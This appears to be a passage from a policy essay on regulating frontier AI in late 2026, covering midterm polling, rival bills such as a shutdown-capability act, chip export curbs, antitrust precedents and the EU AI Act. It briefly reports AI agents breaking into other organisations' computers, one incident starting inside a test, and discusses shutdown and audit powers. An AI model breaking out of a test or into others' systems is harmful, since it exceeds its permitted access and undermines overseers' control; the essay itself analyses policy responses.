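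These figures can all be accurate, because a voter worried about prices, corruption, the war with Iran and a data centre down the road could truthfully call AI a major factor and still not pick it as what drove her vote. The difference matters to politicians, since Callander's officials can ignore voters whose choice wouldn't change. Buchanan's respondents did want action, however, and put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

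One survey does connect data centres to the midterm results. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65 per cent of 1,000 American adults surveyed in August opposed having a data centre built in their community. Among those opponents, 48 per cent intended to vote for the local Democrat for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and favouring Democrats remained after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But Trump had loudly championed data centres, so some people may have opposed them because they had already turned against him, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

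Factors other than AI could account for most of the Democratic gains. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, with economic frustration working against his party. In a survey of about 80,000 voters reported in PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, and most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

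The reason Democrats won matters a lot for premise 5, though it hardly matters for passing an AI law in 2027, since they have the seats either way. If voters mainly punished the president over prices, outsiders regained their leverage by coincidence, not because of the break-ins. In a different economy, the same incidents could have been followed by a Congress with no interest in AI safety.

### Rival bills in early December

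The changes to the FRONTIER Act are the clearest sign that the balance had shifted. As introduced in July, the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would also expand incident reporting. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

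Five months earlier, Trahan had been ready to give up state powers to get a national law, but after the election she no longer had to. This resembles the 1938 drug law, where the deaths affected the content of a pending bill more than the chances of passing one. Here, though, both the incidents and the election contributed.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership in January, prefers his AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. On 9 November he said Congress could pass it before the new members arrived.

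His bill appeared quickly and has gaps as a result. It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not cover the incident that drew attention to it. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, which could leave a new model uncovered just after its release. Romano's complaint about laws written in a crisis fits this draft well, though a committee could easily fix both problems.

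The maximum fine under the bill is $2 million a day, rising to $20 million if a company ignores an emergency order. OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2024 was $6 billion, or about $16 million a day, so the higher fine would have exceeded its daily revenue. At the $70 billion that Axios reported in September 2026, revenue is about $192 million a day, and the same fine is roughly a tenth of that. A fine fixed in dollars gets weaker as a company grows, even if lobbying leaves it unchanged. Setting it as a share of revenue would avoid this problem.

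In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress sets up an agency to oversee it. Another plan would give emergency powers to Homeland Security, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced would give them to the Commerce Department, according to Crowell & Moring. Four conditions helped earlier crises produce lasting rules, and the one most obviously missing now is an agency ready to apply those rules.

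### Committees, filibusters and the veto

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen, who was running to lead the Senate Democrats, supported a joint committee. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*, Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and the Republican Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". On 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen, and Schumer has not said where he stands. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel to protect their own authority.

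This is an ordinary dispute over jurisdiction, and it could delay a law even if the industry did nothing to slow it. The June draft, filed as a single bill, could have gone to as many as eight House committees. A new committee might prevent that, but setting one up takes time and creates conflict with the people whose support the bill needs.

The Associated Press reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the AI industry, which he regards as vital to international competition and the stock market. If he vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If everyone votes, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them, compared with the four Republican senators needed to pass the bill.

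There is still some hope despite those numbers. A new House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members and includes a Republican among its three leaders, and Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their bills with the legislative framework the White House published in March. That framework asks Congress to protect children, contain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI, but a bill could meet all of those aims without addressing AI agents that break into other people's computers.

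On 3 December Trump signed one law in this area, a bipartisan bill on building permits. Under it, regulators will require new data centres to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own power supply, according to *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026). Within a month of the election, voters' anger about electricity bills had produced a binding federal duty on the industry. But the law also limits who can sue to stop a project and reduces courts' power to block construction. NetChoice, a technology industry group, welcomed the law, so it is poor evidence that outsiders can impose rules on firms that resist.

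### Nvidia loses a fight it won in 2025

Controls on chip exports are a better test, because Congress faced nearly the same choice two years running. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks tried to add to the annual defence package a bill giving American companies first claim on advanced AI chips. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support, and the final text omitted it. In December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include three bills in the new package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require a way to track exported chips, and the third would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

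Nvidia was richer in 2026 than in 2025, so a simple version of premise 2 predicts the opposite result. But its reputation had changed. Its chief executive resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. Lau and colleagues write that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left. Congress pressed on with the restrictions anyway, which also suggests that economic dependence on AI shares doesn't always protect a company.

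The case is limited as evidence about AI safety. Nvidia supplies the frontier AI firms but isn't one of them, the scandal had nothing to do with the July break-ins, and fear of China unites the parties as fear of AI so far hasn't. Trump had also said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips. Lawmakers softened the equipment bill, which now lets companies such as the Dutch firm ASML service restricted machines with US permission. The defence package had not yet passed on 4 December, although Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

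### How binding the responses were

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Response | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and September | OpenAI and Anthropic | Pauses in training and testing, one shelved model | No |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Accord on audits and internal controls | No |
| 30 September | FTC | Confirmed an investigation already under way | Can lead to orders |
| 3 November | Local voters | Won 40 of 41 contests against data centres | Yes, locally |
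| 16 November | Commerce Department | Rule on Chinese firms' remote use of restricted chips | Yes |
| 3 December | Congress and president | Electricity duty for new data centres | Yes |
| 3 December | Congress | Three chip bills agreed for the defence package | Not yet |

The binding measures in the table all concern buildings, electricity or chips, and none controls how frontier AI firms train or test models, the activities in which the July incidents began. By early December, Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI safety.

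The lack of a frontier safety law by 4 December could be cited as evidence that outsiders' leverage is shrinking, but it is too early to draw much from it. Only 136 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and that period included an election. President Kennedy signed the 1962 drug law 87 days after the thalidomide story appeared, while the Dodd-Frank Act took 22 months. A frontier safety law signed by May 2028 would be as quick as Dodd-Frank, but it might no longer be useful by then, since OpenAI alone planned to release two flagship models in the autumn of 2026.

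The evidence that public attention helped is also incomplete. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but a single poll can't show how many thought so before July. Politicians' behaviour is more informative. In May and June, a state had just weakened its AI law and Congress was discussing how to override other states' laws. By late November, the representative who wrote the main House bill was adding stronger state laws to it, even though opponents of AI regulation had spent tens of millions of dollars on the election. Nat Purser, who works at a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier, partly because several states had passed laws.

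### Security incidents and ordinary offices

Most of the proposals that the break-ins encouraged concern computer security and would not stop an insurer from automating its claims department. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. Another bill, by Representative Josh Gottheimer, would have a federal agency write standards for using agents safely.

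One part of the response addresses organizational change, but only inside the firms that build AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revised bill would make companies disclose and undergo audits of recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI with few people involved. Auditors could look beyond the companies' own figures and check who sets the research priorities, how often people overrule the agents, and whether anyone could still do the work without the agents. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

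For workers elsewhere, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining, grants to employers who keep their staff, and better workforce data, Crowell & Moring note. The data might eventually reveal gradual harm that no break-in will expose, and the grants could slow some job losses. But the fund would help people adjust to automation without giving customers or regulators any say in which decisions a company automates. Two months before the incidents, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. The FRONTIER Act would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use AI tools built by others.

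## Powers fixed in advance and cases brought afterwards

After the July break-ins, Congress began arguing about who should regulate frontier AI. If it had settled that question earlier, an agency could have acted at once, however rich the firms had become. Outsiders might therefore keep their leverage by getting powers written into law early and using them when the evidence arrives. This was also the cheapest choice in the earlier worked example, though the example assumed that an early law would still work years later. Antitrust cases and the first AI laws give some idea of whether that assumption holds.

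### Keeping a technology correctable

Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes about technology, so he put little faith in better forecasts. He advised choosing options whose faults come to light quickly and are cheap to correct. He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody could estimate that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. He also wanted society to keep several technical options available, and he distrusted projects with long lead times, very large units and specialized infrastructure.

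Suppose an insurer can save $10 million a year by automating its whole claims department, but would have to spend $60 million to rebuild it. If a fifth of the staff keep handling claims, the insurer saves only $8 million a year but could rebuild for $15 million. Over five years, full automation saves $10 million more, but reversing it costs $45 million more. Keeping some staff is therefore better if the chance of a reversal is above about 22 per cent. The insurer may underestimate that chance, since customers bear much of the harm that would justify a reversal. A regulator could correct for this by requiring insurers to keep some experienced staff.

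In their 2018 reassessment, Genus and Stirling argue that writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect much of his remedy. Part of that remedy was for groups with different interests to share power over a technology, each with a veto. But they find that he never explained how to identify the people a technology affects, or how weak groups could gain influence over strong ones. They also see a tension between his preference for small, reversible steps and problems that call for urgent, large-scale change. The missing account of power is the more serious gap here, because an insurance customer whose claim is underpaid has no veto.

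Flexible design also has limits. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, points out that designers need some foresight to know what they may later have to change, which brings back the original information problem. In practice, flexibility often means only a periodic review. Some harms also can't be designed away. For example, a large quantum computer could break current encryption however adaptable its design.

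Governments have sometimes stopped research until they knew more. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a moratorium on early genetic-engineering experiments in the 1970s, which ended when experts were satisfied and laboratories had adopted tighter safety rules. The United States later suspended funding for experiments that could make dangerous flu viruses more transmissible. Public agencies paid for much of this work, and the researchers formed small, closely connected groups. Private companies pay for most frontier AI research, so a government can't stop it by withholding grants.

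### An early agency and a divided industry

Callander proposes two ways to stop an industry's growth from overwhelming its regulators. The first is to give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong. Congress could create a new agency or assign the job clearly to an existing one. If it does neither, companies can seek out the friendliest of several agencies with overlapping powers. Callander asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s.

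Senate rules are supposed to protect such an agency, since repealing its powers would normally take 60 votes. The same rules make it hard to create one, as the stalled AI bills show. They also offer little protection against a hostile president. In February 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's acting director told staff to stop nearly all their work, although Congress hadn't repealed the law that created the bureau. Callander worries that the industry will capture the agency, so he stresses who runs it and whether its staff are lawyers, economists or engineers.

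His other proposal is to let AI firms grow but control the form their growth takes. A law could separate the companies with the most money from those with many jobs and a sympathetic public, for example by keeping model developers apart from the businesses that build applications. AT&T once operated under a similar rule. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay in regulated communications, which kept a very rich company out of the commercial computer industry until the 1980s.

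However, companies with separate owners may still act together politically. An application company that depends on a model developer has good reason to lobby alongside it, and Callander himself counts votes across an industry's whole value chain. The proposal would work best if the companies' interests conflicted, as those of OpenAI's backers and Anthropic did over regulation in the 2026 elections.

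### Meta and a market that had moved

The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 and allowed both. In December 2020 it sued the company, now called Meta, to undo the purchases, claiming that it had bought the two apps to protect a monopoly. The agency had a chance to intervene early, but at that point it lacked evidence or wasn't convinced by it.

By the 2025 trial, people used the apps differently. Americans spent only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at friends' content, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Meta case. They mostly watched videos, as they did on TikTok, which had reached the United States only in 2018. On 18 November, Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and that its share of this wider market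 was too small to make it a monopoly.

The FTC argued that a past violation could justify an order if it was still harming competition. Boasberg replied that Congress could sensibly have written such a law but hadn't. The provision the FTC relied on covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so the agency had to prove that Meta held a monopoly in 2025. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that proving Meta had held one earlier was not enough.

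Boasberg never decided whether Meta had a monopoly in 2012 or 2020, so the FTC might have lost even if it had sued earlier. TikTok's arrival may also have solved much of the problem without the government's help, in which case waiting did little damage. Still, the ruling shows that a regulator can lose power in practice while the statute stays the same. A law on AI could avoid this by letting a regulator remedy the continuing effects of past conduct.

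Meta's persistently high profits didn't count against it either. The FTC cited them, but Boasberg said they could come from good management, better advertising technology or risky investments that had paid off. Outsiders may likewise be unable to use an AI firm's revenue to prove that it has too much power.

### Google's dependent partners

The government won its case against Google, also filed in 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, largely by paying phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. The agreements had run for more than a decade. Mehta then had to choose a remedy as chatbots were beginning to change the market.

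In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on Google, issued on 2 September, Judge Mehta wrote, "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." No witness in the first trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing focused on them. Mehta banned exclusive distribution contracts and made Google share some search data with qualified competitors, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The final judgment followed in December and will last six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). The government had asked for up to ten years and Google for three.

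Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) attributes the mild result to competition from AI. That competition partly explains it, but Mehta said he spared Chrome because Google hadn't used the browser to impose its illegal restraints. AI also broadened the remedy in one respect. Although the case was about search, it set an early rule for the chatbot market, because the ban on exclusive contracts also covers Google's Gemini.

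Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments is better evidence that delay weakens outsiders. He found that a ban would almost certainly cause substantial, and in some cases "crippling", harm to Google's partners and consumers. Businesses had come to rely on money from the company the court was trying to restrain. An AI regulator could face the same difficulty if hospitals or insurers had built their services around a supplier that broke the law. Neither judgment is necessarily final, because the FTC appealed in the Meta case and both sides appealed in Google's.

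### Standard Oil and AT&T

Standard Oil still refined most American oil when the Supreme Court upheld its breakup in 1911, which split it into 34 companies. AT&T was even harder to do without, because it ran most of the country's telephone system and employed about a million people. The Defense Department relied on its network, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop its case. The Justice Department continued the case, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which it did on 1 January 1984.

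These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a dominant firm is beyond outsiders' reach. They also support writing powers into law in advance. The government brought both cases under the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits monopolization in general terms and doesn't mention oil or telephones. The law was 16 years old when the government sued Standard Oil and 84 when it sued AT&T.

But the Standard Oil and AT&T cases are a selective sample, because both are famous victories. The Justice Department sued IBM in 1969 and dropped the case on the day it announced the AT&T settlement, after the computer market had changed greatly. Refined oil and long-distance calls changed more slowly, so the courts had time to finish. The Standard Oil case took more than four years from lawsuit to final ruling, and AT&T's separation came more than nine years after the lawsuit. New frontier models arrive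 every few months, so a lawsuit over them begun today could end with a judgment about products that nobody uses any more.

### The first AI laws

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to fix powers over AI in advance. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a large company therefore grows with its turnover, and would be $2.1 billion for a company with a turnover of $70 billion. The Commission's powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use them.

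The Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and deciding who receives public benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law moved most of them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

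Industry had lobbied for relief, which fits the argument that leverage declines while a law waits to take effect. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, and enforcing the rules without them would have been difficult. The delay alone can't show which reason mattered more. If the EU postpones the rules again after the standards are ready, lobbying will be the more likely explanation.

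New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, these maximums fell to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI takes in $3 million in less than 25 minutes, based on the revenue Axios reported. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but they start only in 2028, which gives the industry time to seek a delay or a federal law that overrides them.

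| Law | Main powers or duties | Applies from | What outsiders could learn about organizational change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents, model tests, fines | August 2026 | How models behave, but little about the organizations using them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Human oversight, records, notice to workers | December 2027 or August 2028 | Where employers and public bodies use AI in sensitive decisions |
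| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports | January 2027 | Serious failures at frontier firms |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of frontier developers | 2028 for audits | Possibly how these firms use their own models, if auditors can examine it |

Only the EU's high-risk rules apply broadly to ordinary workplaces. They require organizations to assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That notice would give a union some of the evidence it now has to get from leaks, but legislators have postponed the Act's high-risk rules.

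Even these rules have a large gap. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims handling. An insurer that used AI to allocate tasks to its staff or monitor their work would have to follow the rules on employment. If it replaced them with AI that settled claims, there would be no staff left for those rules to protect.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

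A company can also bind itself without waiting for a law. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

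Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful rivals would then set the pace. It also said that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet some of the strictest safety requirements alone. It replaced the old pledge with a promise of regular reports on its models' risks and a published plan for improving safety.

The argument about rivals is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that wants to keep up with them. If it is correct, a voluntary pledge is least reliable when competition is fiercest, which is when outsiders most need it. A law that applied to every developer would remove Anthropic's reason for carrying on. The EU and Anthropic both relaxed their rules in 2026, but the EU needed its Parliament and member governments to agree, while Anthropic needed no outside permission.

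Voluntary commitments still have some value. Hegseth issued his ultimatum on the day the new policy took effect, and Anthropic still kept its two limits on military use. In August it announced a pause in some of its training, though the old pledge was gone. The company evidently keeps some safety limits that the law doesn't require, but outsiders can't know beforehand which ones it will keep, and they can't force it to keep the rest.

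### The case against acting early

Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that advocates of AI safety had tried to pass binding rules too soon. He compared the danger of doing so to crying wolf. To win support for strict rules on systems that don't yet exist, advocates have to describe frightening scenarios, and their careful qualifications get lost. If the harm doesn't appear on time, officials may disbelieve a later warning that is better founded. He thought this had already happened with some claims about AI and biological weapons.

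Early rules also impose burdens immediately, while their benefits come later and may be invisible even if the rules succeed. Such rules give opponents a reason to organize. Leicht's main example is SB 1047, a California safety bill that failed in 2024. By then, its opponents knew one another and had practised their arguments. Leading the Future's spending in the 2026 elections fits his prediction that the next fight would be harder.

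Later events give less support to Leicht's doubts about whether early campaigns improve the chances of legislation. In 2025 California passed a narrower frontier safety law, written by the same senator as the failed bill, and New York and Illinois followed. The failed bill may have helped by giving legislators a draft to cut down. Leicht accepts that his advice to wait is weaker if AI's risks arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

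The EU's experience supports part of his case. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act concentrated on particular uses of AI. ChatGPT came out the following year, and negotiators had to add rules for general-purpose models while the bill was going through the legislature. If the original version had passed quickly, it would not have covered the systems that people now worry about most.

Leicht would have put the effort into expert institutions such as the government AI safety institutes, which met less resistance and could build credibility before the next policy window. But institutions without a firm legal basis are easy to redirect. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and moved its mission closer to what the industry wanted. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues for early rules that regulators can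 tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. That would reduce the damage from a bad first draft, but the article acknowledges that this approach moves decisions from elected legislators to experts and makes accountability harder.

A government can also misuse a broad power, whatever legislators intended. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned after the November elections that an administration able to shut down AI models could use that power to censor companies it disliked, and cited the government's treatment of Anthropic. It wants Congress to name the responsible agency, set a clear threshold for intervention and require the government to prove its case to a judge, with a faster procedure for emergencies. These limits would slow the response to a real danger. The Pentagon dispute makes that delay seem acceptable, at least for a power as drastic as a shutdown.

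A clear threshold can also exclude large harms. Cato cites a draft bill from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A claims system that underpaid ten million customers by $90 each would take $900 million from them and fall below the threshold. Even at $110 each, the maker's lawyers could argue that a low settlement isn't lost property. Narrowing the power makes it harder for an administration to abuse, but also less likely to cover gradual harm inside ordinary organizations.

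Clearer liability rules would give the executive branch less discretion. Cato points out that a company is usually liable when an employee harms someone in the course of business, but may not be when an AI agent does the same thing. Congress could close that gap now without predicting which harms will occur or giving any official the power to shut down a model. People could still sue only after discovering that the agent had harmed them, so a customer whose insurer underpaid her claim, for example, would also need a right to see how the company had decided it.
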